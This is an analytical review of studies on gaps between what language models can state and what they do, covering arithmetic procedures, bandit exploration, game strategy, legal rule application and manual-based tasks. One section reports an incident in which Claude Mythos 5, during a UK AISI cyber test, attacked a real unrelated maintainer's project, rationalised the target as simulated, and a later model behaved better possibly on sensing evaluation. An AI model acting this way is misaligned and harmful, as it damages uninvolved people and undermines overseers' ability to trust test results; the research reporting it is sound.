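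*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that without written steps, a transformer with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision can solve only problems in the class AC⁰. These are the problems that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve without getting deeper as the input grows. With *T* written steps, some transformer can compute anything that a circuit of *T* gates can. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains that with no limit on the steps, transformers can simulate any computer program.

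If the number of steps grows only as the logarithm of the input's length, so that doubling the input adds a constant number of steps, the transformer stays within AC⁰. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) has a similar result for TC⁰, a larger class that adds majority-vote gates.

Li, Liu and colleagues also trained small transformers on tasks such as combining a long series of rearrangements, which is like following cups as someone keeps swapping them. Shallow networks succeeded only when they wrote out the steps. The theorem guarantees only that suitable weights exist. Training may not find them, and a model that can do the task in theory can still make mistakes.

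Zhang accepts the theorem but wrongly uses it to argue that multiplication is outside TC⁰. Multiplying two whole numbers is a standard example of a problem inside TC⁰, although it is outside AC⁰. Even AC⁰ circuits can compare two numbers, so none of these limits explains the 9.11 error.

Zhang's own multiplication experiment is the best test of whether instructions can guide execution. Three models first had to multiply five-digit numbers directly, then with a prompt that broke the problem into correct steps:

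| Model | Five digits, direct | Five digits, with steps | Ten digits, with steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10.5% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 95% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 5% | 0% |

At five digits, Claude's and Gemini's success depended almost entirely on the instructions, which contradicts a strong version of the third claim. At ten digits, both models still got at least 95% of the individual steps right but failed every final addition. Zhang regards written steps as a workaround that does not fix the underlying fault. This is a demanding standard, since few people who can explain long multiplication could multiply five-digit numbers in their heads.

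Zhang also predicts that the gap will persist in larger models and reasoning-trained models unless their architecture changes. The internal measurements came mainly from one small model, so they can't test this prediction. Ni compared Gemini 3 with minimal and extended reasoning on elementary number tasks. For numbers longer than the benchmark's usual range, extended reasoning raised accuracy from 63% to 85%. It improved tasks that require carrying out a procedure by about 29 percentage points, but tasks such as comparing numbers or converting formats by only 9. This roughly fits the theory of written steps. However, extended reasoning used 21 times as many tokens, and accuracy on shorter numbers fell from 92.5% to 86.4%.

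### Carrying out a stated procedure

A model may fail at arithmetic because it doesn't recall the right procedure at the right moment. Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, removed this possibility by putting every step in the prompt. They tested 15 open models on 55,000 procedures of 5 to 95 steps. Each procedure starts from two numbers, *S1* and *S2*, and gives every new result its own name. Here is one with five steps, starting from *S1* = 8 and *S2* = 7:

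| Step | Instruction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *S3* = *S1* + *S2* | 15 |
| 2 | *S4* = *S3* − *S2* | 8 |
| 3 | *S5* = *S4* − *S2* | 1 |
| 4 | *S6* = *S4* − *S2* | 1 |
| 5 | *S7* = *S2* + *S5* | 8 |

OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b immediately gave the correct answer, 8. Olmo 3 7B answered 42, the number used in the prompt to illustrate the answer format. Mistral 7B answered 12, then worked through all five steps correctly, reached 8, and answered 12 again.

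Average accuracy fell from 63% on five-step procedures to 20% on 95-step ones. For ten models that usually wrote out their work, Panda and colleagues also checked whether each result followed from the model's own earlier results. The share of steps that these models completed before their first error fell from 89% (about 4.4 of 5) to 28% (about 27 of 95). With a constant 4% chance of error at each step, that share would still fall from 89% to 25%, so these averages don't show that a typical step becomes harder in a long procedure.

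The procedures were harder when steps relied on earlier results. In the simplest version, every step after the first uses only *S2* and the result just before it. In the hardest, a step can use any of the last seven results. Panda and colleagues report a drop of 23.85 percentage points in accuracy. Their detailed results for the ten models show a smaller drop, from 32.4% to 22.1%, so the larger figure may be a relative decline.

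### Missing answers, skipped steps and wrong values

In 29% of the failures at five steps and 43% at 95 steps, the model gave no answer to grade. These failures are poor evidence about arithmetic, because a model can lose track of the required format or never finish. The prompt was also ambiguous, since it asked models to show all their steps but also to output only the answer. If those shares hold for all 15 models, leaving out the missing answers would raise accuracy from 63% to about 71% at five steps and from 20% to about 31% at 95 steps, so most of the decline would remain.

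Models also wrote fewer steps than the procedure required, and did so more often as procedures got longer. A skipped step suggests that the model lost its place or took a shortcut, even if it could have done the calculation, but the model may also have done the step without writing it down. Gpt-oss-120b showed intermediate values in only 15.5% of its outputs and still had the highest overall accuracy, 60%. Some models copied out the procedure without calculating anything, so written steps don't always show that a model did the calculation.

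Wrong values have at least two causes. A model may add the right two numbers incorrectly, or it may lose track of which value belongs to which name and correctly add the wrong two. Arithmetic slips were the most common first error, but tracking errors (using the wrong values, swapping their order or skipping a step) rose from 22.5% of first errors in the shortest procedures to 36.3% in the longest. Models also used the wrong value more often when procedures required values from more than one step back.

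Some of the arithmetic errors were only rounding errors. Allowing results to be off by 1% instead of 0.1% raised the share of steps that Magistral Small completed before its first error from 52% to 85%. Final answers had to match to three decimal places regardless of their size, and some products had about 190 digits. The reference answers for decimals came from ordinary computer arithmetic, which keeps only about 16 digits, so even a perfect calculation could be marked wrong. This probably explains part of why scores were 35 points higher for addition and subtraction than for multiplication and division.

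Large numbers don't explain the whole decline. Even in procedures where every value stayed below 100, accuracy fell from 60% at 5–15 steps to 34% at 85–95 steps.

The averages also hide large differences between models. Mistral 7B got 1.5% of all the procedures right. DeepSeek-V3.2 got 57% right overall, but 97% right on a set of 2,000 easier ones. These started from numbers between 0 and 1, used values from only one step back, and covered all the lengths. In 99% of those, every step that the researchers could check was correct. A transformer can therefore follow a long stated procedure reliably when the numbers are manageable.

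Panda and colleagues did not test commercial frontier models, such as the leading versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini. Ni tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, but on single operations instead of long procedures. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 77% with numbers of ordinary length to 40% with longer ones, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 82% to 50%.

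## Working out the best action and choosing another

A model playing a game or using a computer can work out the right move and then make another, much as Mistral 7B calculated 8 and answered 12. Paglieri and colleagues noticed this knowing–doing gap in BALROG, a 2024 benchmark of games. Models could describe what their moves would lead to but did not use that knowledge when they played.

### Choosing a button

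*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) measured the gap with a bandit problem, a standard model of gambling on slot machines. A player faces several colored buttons and has 50 presses to earn as much as possible. Each button pays a random amount around an average that the player doesn't know. Pressing the best button so far is safe, but an untried button might pay more.

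The upper-confidence-bound (UCB) rule balances the two. It gives each button the value

UCB = average reward so far + √(2 ln *t* / *n*)

where *t* is the total number of presses so far and *n* is the number on that button. The player presses the button with the highest value. The second term is a bonus for buttons that the player has rarely pressed. For an untried button *n* is 0 and the bonus is infinite, so the rule tries every button once before it repeats any.

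The researchers prompted Gemma 2 27B, a Google model from 2024 that is not reasoning-trained, to write down the rule, calculate the values and choose a button accordingly. In the example they published, the model had pressed blue four times and green seven times and had never tried the others:

| Button | Presses | Average reward | Bonus | UCB value | Gemma's UCB value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
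| Blue | 4 | 0.49 | 1.09 | 1.58 | 1.17 |
| Green | 7 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 1.62 | 1.47 |
| Any other | 0 | – | Infinite | Infinite | Infinite |

Gemma's arithmetic was off, but it correctly gave the untried buttons infinite values. It should therefore have pressed one of them. It pressed green.

Schmied and colleagues ran 64 games of 50 button presses each. They measured "knowing" by the model's written reasoning and "doing" by the button it pressed. They counted the reasoning as correct if it gave the highest value to the same button as a correct calculation did. A press was optimal if its button had the highest value of all, and greedy if its button had the highest value only among those already tried. The reasoning was correct 87% of the time, but in those cases the model made the greedy choice 58% of the time and the optimal one only 21%.

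Elsewhere in the paper, the figures are 89% for correct reasoning and 64% for greedy choices. The 58% and 21% may be shares of all presses, including those that followed wrong reasoning. In that case, about two-thirds of the correct calculations led to a greedy choice and about a quarter to the right one. Either way, the model usually didn't choose the action it had calculated to be best.

### One mistake at every press

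Most of these failures are the same mistake. A greedy choice could differ from the optimal one only when the button with the highest value was still untried, so in every greedy failure the model repeated a button it had already tried when it should have tried a new one. Suppose the model tries six of ten buttons and then presses only those six. Pressing each of the other four once would correct this, but a model that never does so gets all 44 remaining presses wrong. It can also get credit for "knowing" at each of those presses just by writing that an untried button has an infinite value.

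Other results from the same researchers support this reading. When Gemma 2 27B chose its own strategy, it tried only about 6.5 of ten buttons in 50 presses. It did almost as well as the UCB rule when the researchers had it press every button once at the start. The model could evidently choose well among buttons it had tried, and its main weakness was exploring too little.

The published example also suggests that the error can come before the action. After giving the untried buttons infinite values, Gemma wrote that green had the highest value and that this was "high enough to warrant another try". It then pressed green, consistent with that conclusion. Claude's explanation of 9.11 and 9.9 had a similar flaw. In a strict knowing–doing gap, Gemma would have concluded that it should press a new button and then pressed green. The scoring can't separate the two cases because it compares only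 the calculated values and the action, not the conclusion between them.

Greedy choices aren't always bad. With 20 buttons, a player following the rule spends 40% of a 50-press game trying each button once. In games of that size, where the models were free to use any strategy, Gemma 2 9B and 27B came closer to the best possible total than the rule did. Schmied and colleagues attribute this to the short game, which is probably right, but it means that a greedy player may sometimes earn more. In the knowing–doing test, the prompt told the model to follow the rule, so its greedy choices were still failures to apply a rule it had stated, but they are weaker evidence that it makes bad decisions.

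Training on text may also pull models towards repetition. The researchers took short records of past button presses and repeated the last press up to 100 times. The smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, chose the repeated button 96% of the time even though another had given a higher reward. The 27B model did so only 14% of the time and mostly made greedy choices instead. A model that continues a pattern in its input can act against a calculation without having misunderstood it.

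*PaperGuide* (2026) includes a similar test with three buttons. Qwen2.5-7B reasoned correctly at only 13.7% of the steps, and then chose the right button in 41.6% of those cases. Random choice would be right a third of the time, so the correct reasoning barely affected the action. The 13.7% figure is oddly low, since guessing would also identify the best button a third of the time. Many of the model's answers may have been unreadable, or the scoring may have required more than naming the right button.

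### Two cafés on a square

The bandit test gives models the rule, whereas *Scaffolding the Strategist* (Singh, 2026) tested whether they could find a strategy themselves and carry it out. The questions come from economist Harold Hotelling's 1929 model of competition. Two cafés choose their locations and prices, and each customer goes to the one with the lower price after adding the inconvenience of walking there. If that inconvenience grows with the square of the distance, the cafés do best by moving far apart, although a spot in the middle of the customers seems more attractive.

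Singh gave eight questions to GPT-4.1-mini, an ordinary model, and GPT-5-mini, a reasoning-trained one. Each question came in three wordings, and each model answered each wording three times. GPT-5.2 then graded the conclusion and the reasoning from 0 to 10. These are the average scores without any extra instructions:

| Question | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| How do prices and profits change if walking becomes easier or harder? | 9.4 | 9.6 |
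| What happens if the rival moves to the center? | 5.9 | 7.6 |
| Does the trouble of walking grow with distance or with its square? | 8.6 | 4.2 |
| How should a café respond to higher costs? | 6.3 | 7.3 |
| Should a new café open, and could the existing one deter it? | 2.5 | 4.6 |
| What strategy explains a rival's moves? | 5.6 | 5.9 |
| When and why did a rival change its strategy? | 7.7 | 7.8 |
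| Where is a hidden rival, and what does it charge? | 3.9 | 5.3 |

The reasoning-trained model did worst relative to the other model on the third question. Its reasoning scored 5.9 on average, but its conclusions scored only 3.6. According to Singh, it made the right comparison and then drew the wrong conclusion, much as Gemma did with the green button.

On the last three questions, GPT-5.2 also judged whether the model had named the right strategy and whether it had carried that strategy out correctly. GPT-4.1-mini named the right strategy in 29.6% of its answers and carried it out correctly in none. GPT-5-mini named it in 37.0% and carried it out correctly in 18.5%.

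These percentages come from only 27 answers per model, nine to each of three questions. GPT-4.1-mini named the right strategy 8 times and never carried it out, while GPT-5-mini named it 10 times and carried it out 5 times. If the models were equally good and every answer were independent, all five successes would still go to the same model about 5% of the time. But the answers weren't independent, because each model answered the same three questions repeatedly. The evidence on GPT-4.1-mini is stronger when it includes the four other versions of the prompt that Singh tried, such as one that separated principles from predictions. Across all five versions, GPT-4.1-mini named the right strategy in 37 of 135 answers and carried it out in one.

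GPT-5-mini seems to have sometimes executed the right strategy without stating it correctly, as well as the reverse. It stated the right strategy in 10 answers and executed it in 5, but Singh reports a gap in 8 of 27 answers (29.6%), which is more than the difference of 5. If these 8 are the answers with the right strategy and the wrong execution, only two answers got both right, and the other three correct executions came without a correct statement of the strategy.

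Two of the three questions also contain impossible numbers. The café area is a square one kilometer on each side, and the inconvenience of walking, in dollars, equals the squared distance in kilometers, so it can never exceed $2. In the question about a change of strategy, the player's café eventually charges $35 and the rival's $21, yet a quarter of the customers still choose the player's, paying $14 more to save at most $2 of walking. In the question about a hidden rival, the player cuts the price by $5 and its share of customers rises only from 42% to 55%, when it should win everyone unless the rival changed its price too. A model could not have calculated a consistent best reply from these figures. Rough answers may have been enough for full marks, but failing to carry out a strategy on such data is weak evidence of a gap.

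Using a model as the judge adds to the doubt. Singh independently graded 180 of the study's 720 answers and matched GPT-5.2's score on 176. But that check covered the scores from 0 to 10, and Singh reports no such check on the judgments that produced the gap. If the judge accepted a loose statement of the strategy but required exact numbers for the execution, that alone would create a gap.

### Reports, internal states and moves

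In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b, a small open reasoning model from OpenAI, navigate a text map to fetch a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. In three examples, the model chose to walk into a wall even though, when asked separately, it correctly said the way was blocked. The researchers picked these examples as illustrations, so the examples don't show how common such moves were.

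They also measured the gap without relying on the model's reports. They used its internal states to estimate where it represented itself on the map, and its choices to estimate how it valued each position. The belief–action gap is the value the model loses by making its actual move instead of the best one according to these estimates. For example, if moving left is worth 0.9 and the model moves up, which is worth 0.4, the gap is 0.5. The average gap was 0.467 when the model had to move at once and 0.268 when it reasoned first.

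Reasoning probably helped, but the size of the improvement is uncertain. The estimated values predicted 29% of the model's moves without reasoning and 45% with it, compared with about 25% for guessing among four directions. The estimates were therefore a poor guide to the model's values, especially without reasoning, and the gap may have shrunk partly because the estimates improved.

The model's moves depended on what it wrote. When the researchers inserted reasoning from another decision, the model tended to make the move that fitted the inserted text, whereas editing its internal states had little effect. But its preferred move typically settled about halfway through the reasoning, usually long before the model stated a choice. Some of the remaining text may therefore have justified a choice the model had already made.

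*Interpretability without actionability* (2026) looked for knowledge only in internal states, using short patient cases written by doctors, some of which described hazards. A simple classifier trained on the internal states of Qwen 2.5 7B distinguished hazardous cases from harmless ones with an AUROC of 98.2%, the chance that a random hazardous case scores higher than a random harmless one. The model's own answers caught only 45.1% of the hazards. The paper reports the difference as a gap of 53 percentage points, but the two figures measure different things. A model could rank every hazardous case above every harmless one and still miss half the hazards if it flagged only the most extreme cases. The classifier also had the advantage of learning from labeled examples, as did the number classifier of Yuchi and colleagues.

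### Judging an attack harmful and attacking

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the attack caused no real-world harm. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulation and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real and unrelated person. The more they added, the more often Mythos 5 answered, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person. But it continued the attack in every run they observed, even with all 16 pieces. When they also added an instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Five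 of the six other models they compared also often attacked in situations where the models had judged that an attack would do harm.

This resembles the other gaps because the model answers a direct question correctly but doesn't use that answer in a task. The direct question may work like the hint in Gick and Holyoak's tumor experiment. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of runs with an attack included explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. In the other runs, the model may have had the relevant knowledge without the task prompting it to use it.

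The gap could also come from the model's priorities. In the bandit test, the task was to follow the rule, whereas here, holding back meant giving up a way to complete the task. A model could classify an attack as harmful and still attack if its training had given more weight to finishing the task than to avoiding harm. In that case, the attack would not be evidence that the model misunderstood harm, and a better grasp of the concept would not prevent it.

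The errors in the models' answers also leaned in one direction, which is presumably not true of errors in counting syllables. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked whether the maintainer was real, every clearly invalid argument they found supported the answer that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but human programmers who use such assistants have these files too. The researchers suspect motivated reasoning, in which a model talks itself into believing its plan is acceptable. This plausibly explains the pattern, but it doesn't establish what caused the original attack.

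A model that treats its target as part of a test can attack it and still judge that harming real people is wrong, because its mistake is about whether the target is real. In August, UK AISI was still unsure how far this explained the incident. The replay makes it a less complete explanation for Mythos 5, but the evidence for some of the other models depends on what the researchers asked. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in just three models: Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5.

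The replay also started just before the attack, with a summary of the work leading up to it, so it measured whether a model would abandon a plan already under way. That may be harder than not starting one. In nine of 43 runs of the original test, Mythos 5 took actions outside the test's limits that affected real people or organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

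Signs of a test can also make a model behave better. The newer Claude Opus 5.5 made no attacks in the replay, but it more often mentioned in its reasoning that someone might be evaluating its alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend). Järviniemi and colleagues think this may explain part of the improvement. If so, the gap between its judgments and its conduct could be wider in ordinary use than in the replay.

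## Stating a legal rule and applying it to a case

In a US federal civil case, the losing side normally has 30 days to appeal, or 60 if the United States or a federal agency is a party. A chatbot that cites the 30-day rule to someone suing a federal agency has cited a real rule but given the wrong deadline. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) uses this rule to argue that a genuine citation doesn't make a legal answer reliable.

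Applying a legal rule takes more judgment than following an arithmetic procedure whose every step is in the prompt, because someone has to decide whether the facts meet the rule's conditions and whether an exception applies. *PLawBench* (2026), a benchmark of practical legal work, reports that models often fail to connect the rule, the facts and the conclusion. They can also get the facts wrong. In a malpractice dispute described in *LegalScope* (2026), the question was whether to allow a second expert appraisal. Alibaba's Qwen3 235B cited relevant rules but added appraisal findings that weren't in the case record.

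### Which version of the law applies

China's Civil Code took effect on January 1, 2021, replacing separate statutes on contracts, property, inheritance and other matters. Courts generally apply the law in force when the relevant events happened, so many later judgments rest on the old statutes. In *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could tell which law governed a case.

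In their example, a guarantee (a promise to pay someone else's debt) is made in 2016 and a court rules on it in 2023. The old law governs because the guarantee was made before the Code, unless an exception applies. The Code can apply retroactively if this would better protect the parties' lawful rights, or if the old law had no rule on the matter. A model that looks only at the date of the judgment would apply the Code without checking any of this. The choice of law can decide the case. If the contract didn't specify the type of guarantee, the old Security Law let the creditor demand payment from the guarantor straight away, while the Code generally makes the creditor pursue the debtor first.

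The researchers collected 51,956 civil judgments from 2022 to 2024, half citing the old statutes and half citing the Code. Models received the facts and the plaintiff's claims, but not the court's reasoning, and had to list the provisions that applied. The court's citations served as the answer key. The score is the number of provisions the model named in the right version, divided by the number either the model or the court named. If the court cited two provisions and the model named both, but one in the wrong version, the score is 1/2.

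The table gives average scores over four random samples of 100 cases of each kind. For the last column, the researchers added a reminder to pay attention to the timing of events and to retroactivity, without stating any rule.

| Model | New-law cases | Old-law cases | Old-law cases with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.701 | 0.237 | 0.416 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.730 | 0.148 | 0.330 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.843 | 0.135 | 0.474 |
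| LegalOne-8B | 0.800 | 0.093 | 0.280 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.746 | 0.092 | 0.394 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.787 | 0.080 | 0.337 |
| Qwen3-80B | 0.798 | 0.028 | 0.386 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.765 | 0.020 | 0.350 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.820 | 0.014 | 0.113 |

Depending on the model, 69% to 94% of errors were citations of the Code where an old statute applied, and at most 14% were the reverse.

### Knowing the rule and noticing that it matters

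Missing knowledge doesn't seem to explain these scores. In one test, the models read 50 provisions and had to say whether each came from the Code or from an older statute. They got 88% to 100% right. In another, they answered 16 questions about which law applied in a given situation. For example, if a contract predates the Code but the dispute concerns performance after the Code took effect, the Code applies. Every model got more than 80% right, which means at least 13 of the 16. Guessing would get half right on both tests, so the weakest models may have had gaps in their knowledge of the timing rules, but those gaps would hardly explain scores near zero.

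The tests were also easier than the cases because the 16 questions included the decisive fact and an instruction to recall the rules on timing, whereas in a case the model had to notice for itself that timing mattered. The reminder helped every model in the table, much as the hint helped students in Gick and Holyoak's tumor experiment. Claude Opus 4.6 is the exception, because noticing the issue wasn't its only difficulty. It scored only 0.156 even when the prompt stated the principle and its main exceptions.

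The reminder's benefit is less certain than the table suggests, because the researchers tested it only on old-law cases. A model that responded by citing old statutes in every case would also have scored higher on that test. Gains on old-law cases can come with losses on new-law cases, as the results for newer models, tested without the reminder, show. When GPT-5.6 Luna went from no reasoning to its second-highest reasoning setting, its score rose from 0.03 to 0.36 on old-law cases but fell from 0.80 to 0.61 on new-law cases.

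Huang and colleagues also compared the models' old-law scores with their scores on three general benchmarks: GPQA (graduate-level science), Humanity's Last Exam (expert academic questions) and LiveCodeBench (programming). The rank correlations were 0.15, 0.16 and 0.19, where 1 means that both tests rank the models in the same order. With the reminder, the correlations rose to 0.47, 0.55 and 0.70. The researchers conclude that the models' tendency to favor newer law kept them from using their reasoning ability.

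That may be right, but the weak correlations are poor evidence for it. They come from 13 combinations of model and reasoning setting (ten for LiveCodeBench), and one combination affects them strongly. Qwen3-30B without reasoning was at or near the bottom on all three benchmarks but had the highest old-law score, 0.292. Leaving it out raises the three correlations to about 0.46, 0.40 and 0.64. Many of the other old-law scores were so close to zero that their order means little.

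### Failed recall and misjudged scope

A model that gives the 30-day deadline in a suit against a federal agency may not have learned the exception, or it may have learned it but failed to apply it. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these causes in *KLEAR*, using Korean exam questions from many fields, including law. Three Korean models gave 5,808 wrong answers to 7,340 questions. GPT-5.4 then used the models' reasoning to assign each error a main cause. It attributed 2,425 errors to recalling a fact or value incorrectly, and 1,401 to stating the right rule but misjudging its scope, a condition or an exception.

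The researchers checked this sorting on 702 of the questions by supplying the necessary knowledge and having two of the models answer again:

| Model | Recall errors corrected | Scope errors corrected |
|---|---|---|
| K-EXAONE | 91.0% | 75.9% |
| Solar Open | 84.7% | 78.9% |

The first column is expected, since a model that lacks a fact should do better once it has the fact. The second column is surprising because supplying the rule corrected more than three-quarters of these models' errors. It should seldom have helped if they already had the right rule and merely failed to apply it. Many "scope errors" may therefore have been gaps in knowledge, such as a rule that the model recalled without its exception. The added text may also have pointed the model to the relevant condition, as the reminder about timing did.

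Some answers would probably have changed on a second attempt even without the added knowledge, because the questions were multiple-choice and the models' answers involved some randomness. Kim and colleagues don't report how often a second attempt succeeded without that knowledge. The sorting still reflects a difference between the two kinds of error, because scope errors persisted in the retest more often than recall errors (24.1% against 9.0% for K-EXAONE, and 21.1% against 15.3% for Solar Open). The researchers treat the retest as supporting evidence, not as a definitive explanation of individual errors.

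They then wrote 287 new questions designed to need the same knowledge as existing ones but more work to apply it. In the easier kind, one rule applies and the solver has to infer that the case meets its condition. In the harder kind, several rules seem to fit and the solver has to decide which one governs. The models answered with no help, with the relevant knowledge, and with the knowledge plus statements about how to apply it:

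| Models | Type of question | No help | Knowledge | Knowledge and how to apply it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Korean models | One rule | 49.1% | 86.8% | 92.7% |
| Three Korean models | Competing rules | 37.0% | 67.6% | 81.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol | One rule | 91.7% | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol | Competing rules | 87.1% | 91.9% | 95.7% |

Even when given the relevant knowledge, the Korean models missed about a third of the questions with competing rules. This is better evidence of failed application than GPT-5.4's labels, since it doesn't depend on interpreting a model's reasoning. But it is weak evidence of how common such failures are, because the researchers kept only questions that a weaker model, GPT-5-nano, got wrong. Only 27 of the 287 questions came from law and administration.

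In one question, a fire investigator hangs activated carbon above some debris to catch vapors, then puts the carbon in a solvent for analysis. This method is called adsorption, which means capturing a substance on a surface. A.X K1, one of the Korean models, answered that it was the headspace method, in which the investigator analyzes the air above the debris. When given definitions of all the methods, it switched to solvent extraction, which was also wrong. It answered correctly only when told that capture on an adsorbent followed by transfer to a solvent counts as adsorption, which left the model little to apply.

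### Omitted rules, reversed exceptions and lost conclusions

Many cases require several rules, with the result of one feeding into the next. For *RuleWeaver*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) built 96 scenarios that each required five rules. The prompt contained 200 rules, including the five needed. They started with simple rules from contracts, policy reports, how-to guides and book summaries, and had a model add conditions, exceptions and conflicts. Another model graded the answers out of 100 using a checklist for each scenario. Of the 11 models tested, GPT-5.5 scored highest, with 53.8, when all five rules came from the same kind of document. When the sources were mixed, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, with 50.3.

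The published failures show how a model can answer wrongly even when it has every rule available. In one scenario, a model applied several rules about a plan but omitted the rule that turned their results into definite duties to pay premiums and corrective funding, so it treated those duties as still pending. Under a rule in the second scenario, interest was due on unpaid fees unless there was an effective written forbearance agreement, in which a creditor agrees to hold off. There was only an email promising a draft, so interest was due. The model reversed the exception and took the missing agreement as a reason not to charge interest. In a third scenario, one rule established that a corrected disclosure blocked any notification or escalation. The model accepted this but ignored it when applying two later rules that depended on it.

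All three kinds of error were common. The right-hand column covers about 290 answers that cited all five necessary rules:

| Error | All answers | Answers citing all five rules |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted a necessary rule | 72.2% | – |
| Misapplied a cited rule | 54.9% | 65.6% |
| Mishandled an exception or conflict | 69.5% | 57.0% |
| Failed to connect the steps | 86.7% | 74.9% |
| Reached a faulty final answer | 64.2% | 66.3% |

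MiniMax-M2.7, one of the weaker models, scored 25.4 with 200 rules in the prompt and still only 40.5 with just the five it needed. Finding the rules was therefore only part of the problem. Similarly, *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports failures on rules with exceptions when the prompt included the full legislation.

A single mistake was enough to count toward these percentages, so they don't mean that models misapplied most rules. Exceptions were the hardest type of rule by a small margin. Models correctly applied 34.6% of the rules with exceptions and 42.7% of those with conflicts, counting omitted rules as failures.

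The lowest score on the checklist was 14.2%, for following the required chain of dependent conclusions. That item gave no partial credit, so an answer could lose every point for one missing link. Yu and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning modes where they could and set Gemini's to low. A chain of thought should help models keep track of intermediate conclusions, so these scores may understate what the same models can do.

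### Following a manual to the end

*Tasks over Application Manuals* (Soni, Murtaza and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, a reasoning-trained model, on rules that filled whole professional manuals. GPT-5 could search the manuals or browse them with tools. One task was to calculate the offense level in US federal criminal cases, a number that helps determine the sentencing range.

In one case, the defendant's crimes were conspiracy to commit bank fraud, conspiracy to make or distribute marijuana, and aggravated identity theft. The first two each get a subtotal:

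| Step | Bank fraud | Marijuana |
|---|---|---|
| Base level | 7 | 24 |
| Size of the loss | +16 | – |
| Number of victims | +2 | – |
| Sophisticated means | +2 | – |
| Maintaining a drug premises | – | +2 |
| Role in the offense | +3 | +3 |
| Subtotal | 30 | 29 |

The calculation excludes the identity theft. Because the two subtotals are only one level apart, the manual requires adding 2 levels to the higher one, which makes 32. A 3-level reduction for accepting responsibility then gives a final level of 29. Someone who did everything else correctly but forgot to combine the two crimes would get 27.

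At best, GPT-5 found the exact level in 15.5% of 200 cases. Its average error ranged from 2.3 to 3.0 levels across the four methods the researchers tried. GPT-5 may still have applied most of the rules correctly, because errors compound over the dozen or so decisions in a case like this one. The answer key is also open to dispute, because prosecutors or defense lawyers proposed the levels in their memoranda. Reviewers checked that the case documents supported each proposal, but a judge might have disagreed.

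The other task was to assign diagnosis codes to 1,000 hospital stays, which averaged about 13 codes each. GPT-5 matched the hospital's full set of codes for at most 1% of stays. Matching every code is a strict standard, and human coders disagree too, but GPT-5's partial scores were also low. It found at most 37% of the codes the hospital had used, and with the method that achieved this, 59% of the codes it proposed were correct.

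Soni and colleagues examined 50 of the failures and recorded where each first went wrong. In seven, GPT-5 stopped before completing the procedure. In five, all sentencing cases, it missed a required element such as a mandatory reduction. In the other 38, it lost consistency partway through. In those of these that involved medical coding, GPT-5 usually chose the wrong family of codes early and then followed that family's rules coherently. In many of these failures, therefore, GPT-5 did not find the rule that governed the case. The researchers did not test whether it could have stated that rule if asked.

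## Whether the gaps shrink in newer and reasoning-trained models

Newer, larger and reasoning-trained models usually have smaller gaps, but some of the gaps return when a model has to answer without writing out its reasoning. GPT-5's trouble with the sentencing manual shows that reasoning training doesn't remove every gap.

A higher score on applying concepts doesn't necessarily mean a smaller gap, because the model may also have become better at explaining them. A gap can also shrink because the model got worse at the stronger of the two skills.

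### Reasoning-trained models in the 2025 tests

DeepSeek built its ordinary model V3 and its reasoning-trained model R1 on the same base model, so they are the fairest pair to compare in the tests by Mancoridis and colleagues. In this table, a score of 0 is perfect. The generation and editing scores are failure rates, and in the other rows a score of 1 is equivalent to guessing.

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
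|---|---|---|
| Judging its own examples (incoherence) | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Classifying | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| Generating | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Editing | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| Grading its own answers | 0.38 | 0.50 |

V3 contradicted about 6.5% of its own examples, roughly three times R1's rate. The difference between two OpenAI models was much larger, with 1.5% for the reasoning-trained o3-mini and 32% for GPT-4o, but GPT-4o was unusually inconsistent for a model without reasoning training. Gemini 2.0, which also had no reasoning training, contradicted only 4.5% of its examples, compared with 8% for the reasoning-trained o1-mini.

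R1 was no better than V3 at generating examples. But the test used only one example per concept, so it would probably have missed any improvement smaller than about 25 percentage points.

R1's editing score is harder to explain, because most of the edits were in game theory, where R1 was the best of the seven models at classifying examples. The grading program may have misread some of its answers. R1's training may also have helped less with open-ended edits than with questions that have one right answer. Both explanations are guesses, and part of the difference may be due to chance.

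The reasoning-trained models also did worse at grading their own answers. On this test, where a higher score is worse, o3-mini and o1-mini both scored 0.66, compared with 0.46 for GPT-4o. But each model wrote its own questions, so a stronger model may have faced harder ones.

### Larger models

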